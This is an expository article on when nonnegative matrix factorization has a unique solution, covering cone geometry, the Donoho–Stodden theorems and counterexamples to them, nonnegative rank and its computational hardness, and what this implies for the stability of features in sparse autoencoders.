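# When Nonnegativity Makes a Matrix Factorization Unique, and What It Does for Sparse Autoencoders

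## What it means for a factorization to be unique

Matrix factorization means writing a matrix X as a product WH. Each column of X is a data point, and each row is a measured quantity. The factorization expresses each column of X as a weighted sum of the columns of W, with the weights in the matching column of H. The columns of W are called atoms, W is the dictionary, and the columns of H are the codes. If X is m × n and there are r atoms, then W is m × r and H is r × n. Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) requires every entry of W and H to be zero or greater, so the atoms' contributions can add up but never cancel.

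People who use the method usually want to interpret the atoms. In remote sensing, a column of X is the light spectrum of one pixel in an aerial or satellite image, an atom is the spectrum of a pure material on the ground, and a code gives the share of each material in the pixel. In text analysis, a column holds the word counts of a document and an atom is a topic. These interpretations make sense only if the data essentially determine the atoms, but in general many different sets of atoms fit the same data equally well.

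### The matrix in the middle

Take any invertible r × r matrix Q. Because QQ⁻¹ is the identity matrix,

X = WH = (WQ)(Q⁻¹H).

So WQ is a second dictionary with codes Q⁻¹H, and the new pair fits X as well as the old one. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes the study of identifiability as the search for conditions that rule out most of these Q's.

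An example with two samples and two measurements shows how much room there is. Let the samples be x₁ = (2, 1) and x₂ = (1, 2), so that

```
X = [ 2  1 ]
    [ 1  2 ]
```

The simplest factorization sets W to the identity matrix I, which makes H equal to X. Then WQ equals Q, so the new atoms are the columns of whatever Q we pick.

| Atoms | Code of x₁ | Code of x₂ | Nonnegative? |
|---|---|---|---|
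| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | yes |
| (3, 1) and (1, 3) | (5/8, 1/8) | (1/8, 5/8) | yes |
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | yes |
| (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | (3/2, −1/2) | (3/2, 1/2) | no |

Suppose the two measurements are absorbances at two wavelengths and the atoms are chemical substances. Both samples are mixtures if the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but pure if the atoms are (2, 1) and (1, 2). A chemist cannot tell from X alone which is correct. Nonnegativity rules out the signed solution at the bottom of the table but allows the other three, along with infinitely many more.

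Some choices of Q produce an equivalent factorization. A permutation matrix only reorders the atoms, and a diagonal matrix with positive entries only rescales each atom and its codes by inverse factors. A factorization is essentially unique, or identifiable, if every other solution differs from it only by reordering and rescaling. Formally, *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) requires that for any other solution (W′, H′) there exist a permutation π and nonzero numbers αₖ such that W′(:, k) = αₖW(:, π(k)) for every atom k. In NMF the αₖ must be positive. A matrix that combines a permutation with a positive rescaling is called a monomial matrix, and *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) uses this term to make the same distinction.

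Any other Q blends the atoms. Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with topics from 1,683 news articles. A standard topic model with no known identifiability guarantee spread words about the 1998 White House scandal over several topics, while a method designed for identifiability returned five topics that a reader can easily name. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the missing guarantee may not explain all of the difference in their results.

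Nonnegativity can rule out blends because Q and Q⁻¹ can both be nonnegative only if Q is monomial, meaning that it only reorders and rescales the atoms. Any Q that blends atoms therefore has a negative entry, either in itself or in its inverse, and it gives another valid factorization only if the entries of W and H are large enough to keep WQ and Q⁻¹H nonnegative. For the atoms (2, 1) and (1, 2), Q⁻¹ has −1/3 off the diagonal, and the old codes are just large enough to stay nonnegative after the subtraction. Zeros in the right places of W and H prevent this, because subtracting from a zero gives a negative entry. If the samples are instead x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1), then X = I, and we can take W = H = I. Then WQ = Q and Q⁻¹H = Q⁻¹ must both be nonnegative, so Q must be monomial. Since X has rank 2, every factorization with two atoms comes from some Q, so this one is unique up to reordering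 and rescaling.

In most real problems, uniqueness is hard to verify. According to *Nonnegative matrix factorization with side information for time series recovery and prediction* (2017), NMF identifiability is equivalent to conditions that are computationally difficult to check. Fu and colleagues add that the known conditions mostly concern the hidden factors W and H, whereas a user would like to test the data matrix X.

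### Cones, walls and zeros

The same facts can be described geometrically. The cone of a set of vectors consists of all their nonnegative combinations. For two atoms in the plane, it is the infinite wedge between them. The nonnegative orthant consists of all vectors with no negative entry. In two dimensions it is a quarter of the plane, and in three it is shaped like the corner of a room, where two walls meet the floor. Its flat sides (the walls and the floor) are called facets, and on each facet one particular entry is zero. Finding an NMF with r atoms means finding r vectors whose cone contains all the data points and stays inside the orthant.

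In the example, x₁ has slope 1/2 and x₂ has slope 2. One atom can point anywhere between the horizontal axis and x₁, the other anywhere between x₂ and the vertical axis, and every such pair gives a valid NMF. If x₁ lay on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis, each atom would have only one possible direction.

In three dimensions, we can picture the nonnegative orthant by slicing it with the plane on which a vector's entries sum to one. The slice is a triangle. Three atoms form the corners of a smaller triangle inside it, and the data points lie within that smaller triangle. Dividing each column of X by its sum puts every data point on the plane. Fu and colleagues show that if we also scale each atom so its entries sum to one, the entries of each code sum to one. This scaling requires the dictionary W to be nonnegative.

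The codes lie in their own nonnegative orthant, which has one axis per atom. A code on a facet of that orthant has a zero for one atom, so the atom contributes nothing to that data point. A sparse code has many zeros, so it lies on many facets at once and therefore on a low-dimensional face, such as an edge.

### Unique is not the same as correct

A factorization can be unique without being the one that generated the data. Let X = I again, and suppose that a process with signed weights produced these data from the atoms (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Half of the first atom minus half of the second gives (1, 0), and half of each gives (0, 1). NMF with two atoms has exactly one solution here, the two axes, but those are not the atoms that produced the data. The unique solution recovers the true atoms only if the data came from a nonnegative factorization with the assumed number of atoms. Donoho and Stodden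 therefore treat uniqueness and correctness as separate questions in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*

Uniqueness also depends on the criterion used to select a solution. Fu and colleagues point out that, for data from the same generating model, NMF may be identifiable under one criterion and not under another. Nonnegativity alone may allow a range of dictionaries, and adding a rule, such as preferring the atoms that span the smallest volume, may be enough to determine one.

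Fitting W and H together is a nonconvex problem, so a search that only moves downhill can get stuck at a local optimum that fits worse than the best solution. Two runs of an algorithm can therefore give different answers even when the best solution is unique, and they can also agree just because they started from the same place.

Most uniqueness theorems assume exact data, X = WH. Real measurements are noisy, so users fit X ≈ WH instead, usually by minimising the sum of squared errors. If noise moves the earlier samples on the axes to (1, 0.05) and (0.05, 1), the factorization is no longer strictly unique, because each atom can rotate within a gap of about three degrees, but this is harmless for most purposes. In larger problems, noise also tends to raise the rank of X until no exact factorization with r atoms exists. It is then more useful to ask how far the atoms can move before the fit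 gets noticeably worse.

### From spectra and faces to neural networks

Chemists had met this problem by 1971, when Lawton and Sylvestre split the spectra of two-component mixtures into nonnegative concentrations and nonnegative pure spectra, a technique called self-modeling curve resolution. *Positive matrix factorization* (Paatero and Tapper, 1994) presented a nonnegative model as a new variant of factor analysis. According to Fu and colleagues, Paatero and his co-workers conjectured that same year that the method works so well because the factorization is unique under realistic conditions; proofs came later. Fu and colleagues also trace related ideas in geoscience back to the 1960s, and by the 1990s researchers in remote sensing were recovering the spectra of ground materials with what we now call NMF.

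NMF gained wide attention in 1999, when Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung reported in *Nature* that it finds parts such as noses and eyes in photographs of faces. Fu and colleagues ran Lee and Seung's algorithm on 13,232 face images with 49 atoms and also got facial parts. The fact that the atoms look like parts doesn't prove that a different set of 49 would fit the images less well.

The question has come up again in the study of neural networks. A network turns each input into vectors of numbers, called activations, and a single entry often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation vector x as a combination of a few atoms from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes the code h = ReLU(E(x − b) + c), where E is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets (biases), and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A decoder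 then rebuilds the activation as Wh + b. Training adjusts all of these to bring the rebuilt vector close to x, while a penalty on the codes keeps them sparse. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. Their software also applies a ReLU, but this rarely changes the result because the k largest entries are almost always positive.

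With b subtracted from every activation, an SAE is an approximate factorization X ≈ WH with nonnegative codes. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe the decomposition as an ordinary linear matrix factorization. Unlike NMF, it allows dictionary entries of either sign, which makes it a semi-nonnegative factorization, and it requires the encoder to produce the codes. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) follows the usual practice of fixing every atom's length at one, which removes the rescaling ambiguity and leaves only the order of the atoms undetermined.

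The size of the dictionary is a bigger departure, because the definitions of essential uniqueness above assume that r is no larger than m or n. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 atoms on a layer of 512 neurons. With more atoms than dimensions, there are nonzero vectors v for which Wv = 0, and adding v to a code doesn't change the reconstruction. So even when the dictionary is fixed, the codes are not unique unless sparsity or nonnegativity rules out the alternatives.

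People who interpret a network want to treat each atom as a feature, a concept the network itself uses, so that they can monitor it or turn it up and down. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) argue that hoping to list all of a model's features presupposes one objective decomposition, and they tested that assumption. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. After matching the atoms of two runs one to one, they counted an atom as shared if it and its encoder weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the same counterpart (a value of 1 means the same direction). For an SAE with about 131,000 atoms on the language model Llama 3 8B, the runs shared 30% of their atoms. Across nine runs on the much smaller Pythia 160M, about 35% of the atoms in a run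 appeared in none of the other eight.

An accurate description also does not mean that an atom will reappear in another run. One atom in the experiment responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for accuracy, but its closest match in the other run had a similarity of 0.10.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to local optima. Their data could also mean that many dictionaries are about equally good, in which case better training would not favor any one of them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tentatively supports this second reading. It finds that atoms that fail to reappear can still span a subspace that other runs recover. A Q that blends a group of atoms would produce this pattern, because the blends span the same space. The paper also finds that the unstable atoms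 contribute little to reconstruction, so a raw count of lost atoms probably overstates the problem.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use agreement between runs as their working definition of identifiability, because nobody has the true concepts to compare with. Runs that disagree cannot all have found those concepts. Agreement is weaker evidence, because it may come partly from a shared random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same seed, and they suspect that this helped another team match atoms across layers of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists identifiability among the field's open concerns and recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

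### The order of checks

To test whether a factorization is unique, one can start by checking where the data lie in the orthant and whether enough of them reach its facets to determine the cone. The number of atoms, r, comes next, because a factorization can be unique only for a given r. If freedom remains, it is worth measuring before choosing an extra condition to remove it, since some atoms may be fixed while others can still move. That condition could be pure samples, well-spread codes with the smallest volume, sparsity or statistical independence, and the choice should depend on what is plausible for the data. The same checks apply to an SAE, which has a signed dictionary and far more atoms than dimensions. An SAE is already sparse, so the remaining question is whether the nonnegativity of its codes narrows the choice of factorization any further.

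## The two nested cones and the first uniqueness theorem

In 2003 Donoho and Stodden, both in Stanford's statistics department, described NMF as a search for a cone that fits between an inner cone, generated by the data, and an outer one, the nonnegative orthant:

cone(X) ⊆ cone(W) ⊆ nonnegative orthant

The left inclusion holds because the codes are nonnegative, and the right one because the atoms are. If the r atoms are linearly independent, their cone is simplicial, with exactly r edges, one along each atom. The cone then determines the atoms up to order and length, and the atoms determine the codes. So the factorization is essentially unique when only one cone with r generators fits between the data and the orthant.

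### Nonnegative codes alone are not enough

Suppose that only the codes have to be nonnegative. The atoms may then have entries of either sign, and the outer cone disappears. Any simplicial cone around the data now lies inside a larger one, which contains the data too. With two atoms, one matrix is enough to show this:

```
Q = [  1.25  −0.25 ]      Q⁻¹ = [ 5/6  1/6 ]
    [ −0.25   1.25 ]            [ 1/6  5/6 ]
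```

The new atoms are 1.25w₁ − 0.25w₂ and 1.25w₂ − 0.25w₁, which lie just outside the old wedge on either side. Because Q⁻¹ has no negative entry, Q⁻¹h is nonnegative for every nonnegative code h. The code (1, 0) becomes (5/6, 1/6), and (0.4, 0.6) becomes about (0.43, 0.57). Each further application of Q widens the wedge again, so there are infinitely many solutions.

For r atoms and a number t between 0 and 1, let Q⁻¹ = (1 − t)I + (t/r)J, where J is the r × r matrix of ones. Each old atom is then a blend of one new atom and the average of all the new atoms. The example has r = 2 and t = 1/3. The construction leaves the atoms unchanged only when r = 1, because a single atom has no others to blend with.

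Fixing the length of every atom doesn't help, since we can rescale the new atoms afterwards. Nonnegative codes alone are therefore never enough to make a semi-nonnegative factorization with two or more atoms unique, and this includes the factorizations that sparse autoencoders produce. But this particular enlargement removes every zero from the codes, so a sparsity requirement can rule it out.

Matrices with a nonnegative inverse can also reduce the freedom if we apply them to the data instead of the atoms. In *Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Data Preprocessing*, Gillis (2012) multiplies X on the right by such a matrix Q, and looks for a Q that gives XQ many zeros while keeping it nonnegative. This pushes the data points outward, which enlarges the inner cone and leaves less room for the middle one. If XQ = WH, then X = W(HQ⁻¹) and HQ⁻¹ is nonnegative, so every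 solution for the new data gives one for the old data. The reverse doesn't always hold, so the method selects among the solutions for X without showing that X had only one.

### Data that stay off the walls

With the outer cone restored, the atoms can move outward only as far as the orthant's walls. They still have room to move if the data lie away from the walls. Suppose every entry of X is positive and there are p measurements and p atoms. One solution uses the unit vectors e₁, …, e_p as atoms, so each code equals its data point. Donoho and Stodden construct another from the atoms e_j + δ1, where 1 is the vector of ones and δ is a small positive number that tilts every atom slightly toward the diagonal of the orthant.

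To find the new code of a data point x, let s be the sum of its entries. Solving x = Σ h_j(e_j + δ1) gives

h_j = x_j − δs / (1 + pδ),

so every entry drops by the same amount. For x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and δ = 0.2, the drop is 0.2/1.6 = 0.125 and the code is (0.375, 0.175, 0.075). For this point any δ up to 0.5 works, and at 0.5 the last entry reaches zero.

Donoho and Stodden say that δ only has to be smaller than the smallest entry of X, which is true if the entries of each data point sum to one, but not in general. For x = (100, 1, 1) and δ = 0.5, the formula gives −19.4 in the last two places. The error is harmless because each data point can be rescaled to sum to one without changing its direction.

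Their further conclusion that uniqueness requires zeros in the data is too strong, because their argument assumes as many atoms as measurements. *Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) gives a 6 × 6 matrix X with no zeros whose NMF with three atoms is unique. The six columns of H are the rearrangements of (1, 0.3, 0), and W is the transpose of H. The entries of X range from 0.09 to 1.09. The data points lie in a three-dimensional slice of a six-dimensional orthant and touch none of its walls, but each atom touches two of them. Replacing 0.3 with 0.5 allows a second solution.

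### A round cone that leaves one choice

Let the number of atoms again equal the number of measurements. If every axis contains a data point, cone(X) fills the whole orthant. Donoho and Stodden use an "ice-cream cone" to show that the factorization can be unique even when the data cover much less of the orthant.

C = {x : x₁ + … + x_p ≥ √(p−1) ‖x‖},

where ‖x‖ is the ordinary length of x. It is a round cone about the diagonal, and it touches each facet of the orthant along one ray. In three dimensions, on the plane where the entries sum to one, the orthant appears as a triangle and C as the circle inscribed in it, which covers about 60% of the area. No simplicial cone fits between C and the orthant except the orthant itself. So if cone(X) contains C, the unit vectors are the only possible atoms.

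The proof uses dual cones. The dual K* of a cone K is the set of vectors y with yᵀx ≥ 0 for every x in K.

1. Duality reverses inclusion. If K lies inside L, a vector that has a nonnegative product with everything in L also has one with everything in K, so L* lies inside K*.

2. The orthant is its own dual. Two vectors without negative entries have a nonnegative product. If y has a negative entry in place j, its product with e_j is negative, so y is not in the dual.

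3. The dual of C is the wider round cone C* = {y : y₁ + … + y_p ≥ ‖y‖}. C contains the vectors within a certain angle of the diagonal, and C* contains those within 90° minus that angle. For p = 3 the two angles are about 35.3° and 54.7°. Every e_j lies exactly on the surface of C*, because its entries sum to 1 and its length is 1.

4. Now let Γ be any simplicial cone with C ⊆ Γ ⊆ orthant. Taking duals turns this into orthant ⊆ Γ* ⊆ C*. The dual Γ* is also simplicial and has p edges.

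5. Each e_j must lie on an edge of Γ*. Suppose e_j = a + b with a and b in Γ*. Both are then in C*, so their entries sum to at least ‖a‖ and ‖b‖. Hence 1 ≥ ‖a‖ + ‖b‖ ≥ ‖a + b‖ = 1. All of these must be equal, which happens only if a and b point in the same direction. So e_j is not a blend of other directions in Γ*.

6. The p unit vectors account for all p edges of Γ*, so Γ* is the orthant. Taking duals once more shows that Γ is the orthant too.

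In three dimensions, steps 4 to 6 correspond to a triangle whose corners lie on a circle. No other triangle inside the circle can contain it.

With only two measurements, C is the entire quarter-plane, so two atoms in the plane need data on both axes. With three or more measurements, no data point needs to lie on an axis. Fu and colleagues describe later work that places the same round cone in the space of codes, which considerably relaxes the conditions of the uniqueness theorem.

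### The theorem about parts and positions

Data points on the facets can also fix the cone more directly. If each side of the triangle in the three-dimensional picture has two different data points on it, then any triangle inside it that contains all the points must have a side along each of the same three lines, so it is the whole triangle. In r dimensions, r − 1 linearly independent points on a facet determine the flat surface that the facet lies in, and if every facet has that many, only one cone fits. The perpendicular to each facet is then an edge of the data cone's dual, and the proof ends as it did for the round cone.

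One data point per facet does not guarantee uniqueness. The points (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) have exactly two factorizations with three atoms, one with the unit vectors as atoms and the other with the data points themselves. Laurberg and colleagues add a fourth point, (3, 1, 1), which lies on no facet but is outside the cone of the other three. This rules out the second factorization. The first is now unique with only one point per facet, so having r − 1 points per facet is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary.

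Donoho and Stodden apply the facet argument to pictures of an object with P movable parts, each of which can take A positions, or "articulations". Each part in each position is an atom, so r = AP. They assume three rules:

- **R1, generative model.** Every image is a nonnegative combination of nonnegative atoms, and atom w(q, a) shows part q in position a.
- **R2, separability.** For each atom there is a pixel at which that atom equals 1 and all the others equal 0.
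- **R3, complete factorial sampling.** The data contain all Aᴾ images that combine the positions of the parts.

Let V be the span of the atoms. By the first uniqueness theorem, exactly one cone with r generators contains the data and lies in the part of the orthant inside V. Any NMF with r atoms therefore recovers the true atoms, up to order and scale.

Under R2, each atom has a marker pixel that shows how much of that atom an image contains. A vector in V without negative entries therefore has a code without negative entries, so the part of the orthant inside V is exactly cone(W), and one particular atom is absent on each of its facets. Other authors usually use "separability" for a condition on the codes, that for each atom some data point consists of that atom alone. Transposing X turns one condition into the other. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011) showed that separability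 alone, without R3, is enough for an efficient algorithm.

Rule R3 is supposed to supply the r − 1 independent points on each facet. Every image in which part q is not in position a lies on the facet for w(q, a), so each facet contains many images. For each of the other r − 1 atoms, Donoho and Stodden average the images on the facet that contain that atom. They state that each average is zero at the marker pixels of all atoms but one, which would make the averages independent.

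This is wrong when the object has more than one part. An image that shows the left arm raised also shows the right arm somewhere, so the average is also nonzero at the right arm's marker pixels. Every image shows each part in exactly one position, so its code entries sum to the same number for every part. This gives P − 1 equations, which leave at most r − P independent images on a facet. For four limbs with four positions each, a facet holds 192 images, but only 12 are independent, and the proof needs 15.

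The theorem itself is also false in one case. Pan and Doshi-Velez, in *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, consider two parts with two positions each:

```
X = [ 1  0  1  0 ]   first part, position 1
    [ 0  1  0  1 ]   first part, position 2
    [ 1  1  0  0 ]   second part, position 1
    [ 0  0  1  1 ]   second part, position 2
```

These data satisfy R1 to R3 but have two factorizations, X = IX and X = XI, so the four atoms can be either the four part positions or the four complete images. The images are linearly dependent, which Donoho and Stodden's definition of a simplicial cone allows. Laurberg and colleagues discuss the same matrix with its rows reordered and trace it to Thomas's 1974 answer in *SIAM Review*. They point out that no invertible Q connects the two factorizations, because the images span only three dimensions and the part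 positions span four. So the Q's describe all the solutions only if the rank of X equals r.

Pan and Doshi-Velez restrict the theorem to A > 2. For two parts, we can confirm their version by counting atoms. An image has two nonzero code entries, so any atom used to build it shows either one of its part positions or both. If we remove the atom for one position, every image with that position needs its own pair atom. A dictionary of pairs has A² atoms, while a dictionary of single positions has 2A. These sizes are equal only when A = 2. For larger A, any dictionary that mixes pairs and single positions also needs more than 2A atoms.

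Laurberg and colleagues present one of their theorems as a stronger version of Donoho and Stodden's. It requires a marker for each atom in one factor and enough well-placed zeros in the other. But it assumes that the rank of X equals r, so it doesn't cover objects with several parts either.

### The Swimmer experiment

Donoho and Stodden tested the theory on images of a stick figure. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels, with a 12-pixel torso in the middle and four 6-pixel limbs. Each limb can take four positions, which gives 16 limb positions in total and 4⁴ = 256 images. They ran Lee and Seung's published NMF code on these images.

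The 16 atoms it returned matched the 16 limb positions well, but several atoms also contained faint copies of the torso. The result is encouraging for the limbs, but the test was easy because the images contain no noise, the number of atoms was right, and the comparison was by eye.

The torso makes the factorization non-unique, although Donoho and Stodden describe it as a deviation from their rules that matters little. We can give each atom of limb q a share t_q of the torso, the same in all four positions. Every image contains each limb exactly once, so the torso is reconstructed exactly whenever t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ = 1. We can divide it equally, attach all of it to the left arm, or choose any other split. Each choice gives an exact NMF with 16 atoms, so the quality of the fit doesn't favor any of them.

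These dictionaries satisfy R1 to R3, since the limbs keep their marker pixels. Swimmer is therefore a counterexample to the claim that any NMF recovers the true atoms. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem guarantees a single cone only inside V, and each way of dividing the torso gives the atoms a different span. Pan and Doshi-Velez prove that this freedom arises whenever some pixel is nonzero in every position of a part. If every position of one arm covered the shoulder, the effect would be the same, because some of the shoulder's brightness could move to the atoms of another limb.

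The torso is present in every image, so we cannot determine from the data which atom it belongs to. Images of limbs without a torso would resolve this ambiguity, because their torso pixels would be zero, so no atom used in them could contain any of the torso. Without such images, one can subtract from each pixel its smallest value across the data. For Swimmer, this removes the torso and leaves the limbs unchanged, and Pan and Doshi-Velez show that the factorization is then unique. Laurberg and colleagues also mention affine NMF, which fits a constant offset alongside the atoms.

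Few real datasets come close to satisfying R3. An object with ten parts, each with four possible positions, would need 4¹⁰ images, more than a million. In photographs of people or animals, the parts also move together, so many combinations never occur. However, uniqueness doesn't require complete sampling. By the same count as before, two parts with three positions each still have a unique factorization if one of the nine images is missing. But if only five images remain, they can themselves serve as the atoms of an exact factorization, which then doesn't need the six part positions.

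R1 is also hard to satisfy because it requires brightness to add where parts overlap, and a solid object hides whatever is behind it. Laurberg and colleagues tested this with pictures of a man, a dog and the sun, in which the man and the dog overlap. They gradually reduced the brightness of the overlap from the sum of the two figures toward that of a single figure. NMF still recovered the original parts when the reduction was small. Beyond a certain size, it returned the man without the overlap, the dog without the overlap, and the overlap as a separate atom.

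Because of the equations between the limbs, Swimmer has a rank of only 13, although factoring it exactly takes 16 atoms, as *Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Using Linear Optimization* (2013) reports for a version with 220 pixels per image. If r were set equal to the rank, no exact NMF would exist.

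## Choosing the number of components: nonnegative rank and its cost

An exact factorization can be essentially unique for at most one number of atoms, r. Suppose X = WH with r atoms. We can add any nonnegative vector as an extra atom and set all its codes to zero. We can also split an atom w into two nonnegative pieces, w = u + v, and give both pieces the codes of w. Neither step changes the product, so X has infinitely many exact factorizations with r + 1 atoms. Uniqueness is therefore possible only at the smallest r for which X has an exact NMF, which is called the nonnegative rank of X, or rank₊(X).

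### Rank and nonnegative rank

The ordinary rank is the smallest r for which X = WH when the factors may have either sign. Every NMF is also a factorization of that kind, and X = IX and X = XI are always available, so

rank(X) ≤ rank₊(X) ≤ min(m, n).

The two ranks agree when rank(X) is 1 or 2. Data of rank 2 lie in a plane, the plane cuts the orthant in a wedge, and the two edges of the wedge can serve as atoms. For data of rank 3, the slice through the orthant is a polygon. Three atoms are enough only if some triangle fits inside the polygon and still contains the data, and sometimes none does:

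```
X = [ 1  1  0  0 ]
    [ 1  0  1  0 ]
    [ 0  1  0  1 ]
    [ 0  0  1  1 ]
```

This is the earlier matrix of two parts with two positions each, with its rows reordered. Rows 1 and 4 sum to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do rows 2 and 3. The first three rows are independent, so the rank is 3. Every data point satisfies x₁ + x₄ = x₂ + x₃ = 1, so x₁ and x₂ determine the rest, and each can range from 0 to 1. The polygon is therefore a square, and the four data points are its corners. Three atoms are not enough, because they would have to lie in the span of the data, and no triangle inside a square contains all four corners.

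We can also show this from the zeros alone. In *Computing Lower Bounds on the Nonnegative Rank via Non-Convex Optimization Solvers*, Baeckelant, Vandaele and Gillis (2026) describe a lower bound based on a "fooling set", a set of positive entries in different rows and columns such that, for any two of them, (i, j) and (k, l), X has a zero at (i, l) or (k, j). An NMF writes X as a sum of r terms, each an atom times its row of codes. A term that is positive at both (i, j) and (k, l) is also positive at (i, l) and (k, j), and the other terms can't cancel it, so X would be positive there too. Each term can therefore be positive at no more than one entry of the fooling set, so X needs at least as many atoms as the set has entries.

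In the example, the positions (1,2), (2,1), (3,4) and (4,3) form a fooling set. The zero at (2,2) separates the first two, the zero at (3,3) separates the last two, and the zeros at (1,4), (1,3), (2,4) and (4,1) separate the other pairs. The nonnegative rank is therefore 4.

Even with the right r, the factorization of X is not unique, because IX and XI, the two factorizations given earlier, both have four atoms. These are the only two, because X has no 2 × 2 block of ones. Each term therefore covers at most two of the eight ones, and four terms must cover them in pairs. The ones form a ring in which neighbours share a row or a column, and a ring of eight splits into neighbouring pairs in only two ways. Pairing by rows gives IX, and pairing by columns gives XI.

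The gap between the two ranks can be much larger. The n × n matrix with entries (i − j)² has rank 3 for every n ≥ 3, because (i − j)² = i² − 2ij + j² has three terms. Baeckelant and colleagues cite a lower bound on its nonnegative rank that grows with n and reaches 13 at n = 1,000. *Dagstuhl Report 13082* (2013) credits Yaroslav Shitov with showing that a nonnegative n × n matrix of rank 3 has nonnegative rank at most 6n/7 when n ≥ 7. Fooling sets don't always give the exact nonnegative rank. For the 5 × 5 matrix of squared differences, the largest fooling set has three entries, but covering the positive entries takes four all-positive rectangles, so the nonnegative rank is at least four.

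### Why the number is hard to compute

Vavasis (2007) proved in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization* that deciding whether rank₊(X) = rank(X) is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can always decide this in time polynomial in m, n and r.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of p variables so that every clause on a list holds. A clause contains three literals, each a variable or its negation, and holds if at least one literal is true. Vavasis represents each variable by a small factorization problem with exactly two solutions. These correspond to the only two triangles inside the unit square that contain the points (0, 1/2), (1, 1/2), (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 3/4). One triangle has the left side of the square as an edge and its third vertex at (1, 1/2), and the other is its mirror image.

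To turn this picture into a matrix, we put each point's distances from the left, right, bottom and top sides in a column and multiply by 4:

```
[ 0  4  2  2 ]
[ 4  0  2  2 ]
[ 2  2  1  3 ]
[ 2  2  3  1 ]
```

The atoms can be either (0, 1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1, 1), or (1, 0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 1, 1). So the factorization may not be unique even when the rank and the nonnegative rank are both 3.

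The full construction gives each variable its own copy of the square, with one triangle representing true and the other false. It also adds one coordinate per clause and a data point b that links the squares. Each false literal in a clause adds at least 1/(8p) to what the atoms contribute to b in that clause's coordinate. Because b is only 2.5/(8p) in that coordinate, a clause can have two false literals but not three. A suitable set of atoms therefore exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a fast test for rank₊(X) = rank(X) would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

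This construction needs more atoms as the number of variables grows, so it leaves open whether the problem is easy for small r. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* gives an algorithm that is polynomial in m and n for every fixed r, by expressing the question as a system of polynomial inequalities. Known methods for solving such systems take time exponential in the number of unknowns but polynomial in everything else, so the system must have few unknowns. Using one unknown per entry of W and H would give (m + n)r. If rank(X) = r, two unknown r × r matrices are enough, because the atoms lie in the span of X's columns and the rows of H lie in the span of its rows. When rank(X) < r, the paper used a number of unknowns exponential in r. Moitra (2012), in *A Singly-Exponential Time Algorithm for Computing Nonnegative Rank*, reduced this number to 2r², cutting the running time from (mn)^O(r²2ʳ)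 to (mn)^O(r²).

*Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* also shows that, in general, the exponent probably has to grow at least as fast as r. An algorithm with a slower-growing exponent would solve 3-SAT with N variables in time 2^o(N), which would contradict a standard conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. For separable data, the same paper gives an algorithm whose exponent does not depend on r.

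None of this gives a practical method. For a 100 × 100 matrix and r = 5, (mn)^(r²) is 10¹⁰⁰. According to *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017), solvers at the time could not even test whether a 4 × 4 matrix has nonnegative rank 3, and Baeckelant and colleagues still know of no practical implementation of the fixed-r algorithms. They instead use bounds on the nonnegative rank. Any explicit factorization gives an upper bound, and a fooling set gives a lower bound.

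### Arbitrary solution sets and irrational atoms

Vavasis left open whether every "yes" answer to exact NMF has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Several references nevertheless cite Vavasis for the claim that exact NMF is NP-complete, which would require such proofs. Shitov (2016) showed in *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* that exact NMF is equivalent to the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. A polynomial-time algorithm for exact NMF would therefore yield one for that problem too.

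The same theorem describes how uniqueness can fail. For any polynomial with rational coefficients, Shitov constructs a matrix whose factorizations, up to the order of their terms, correspond one-to-one with the polynomial's zeros in the unit cube. These factorizations can therefore form a single point, a curve or several separate pieces. The theorem doesn't cover factorizations with r = rank(X), the case that most uniqueness theorems address.

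Even when all the data are rational, an NMF with the fewest possible atoms may also need irrational entries. Chistikov, Kiefer and colleagues (2016), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Requires Irrationality*, give a 6 × 11 rational matrix that has an NMF with five atoms only if some entries involve √2, and needs six atoms if all entries must be rational. Shitov (2016), in *The nonnegative rank of a matrix*, independently found a 21 × 21 integer matrix that needs 19 atoms with real entries and at least 20 with rational entries.

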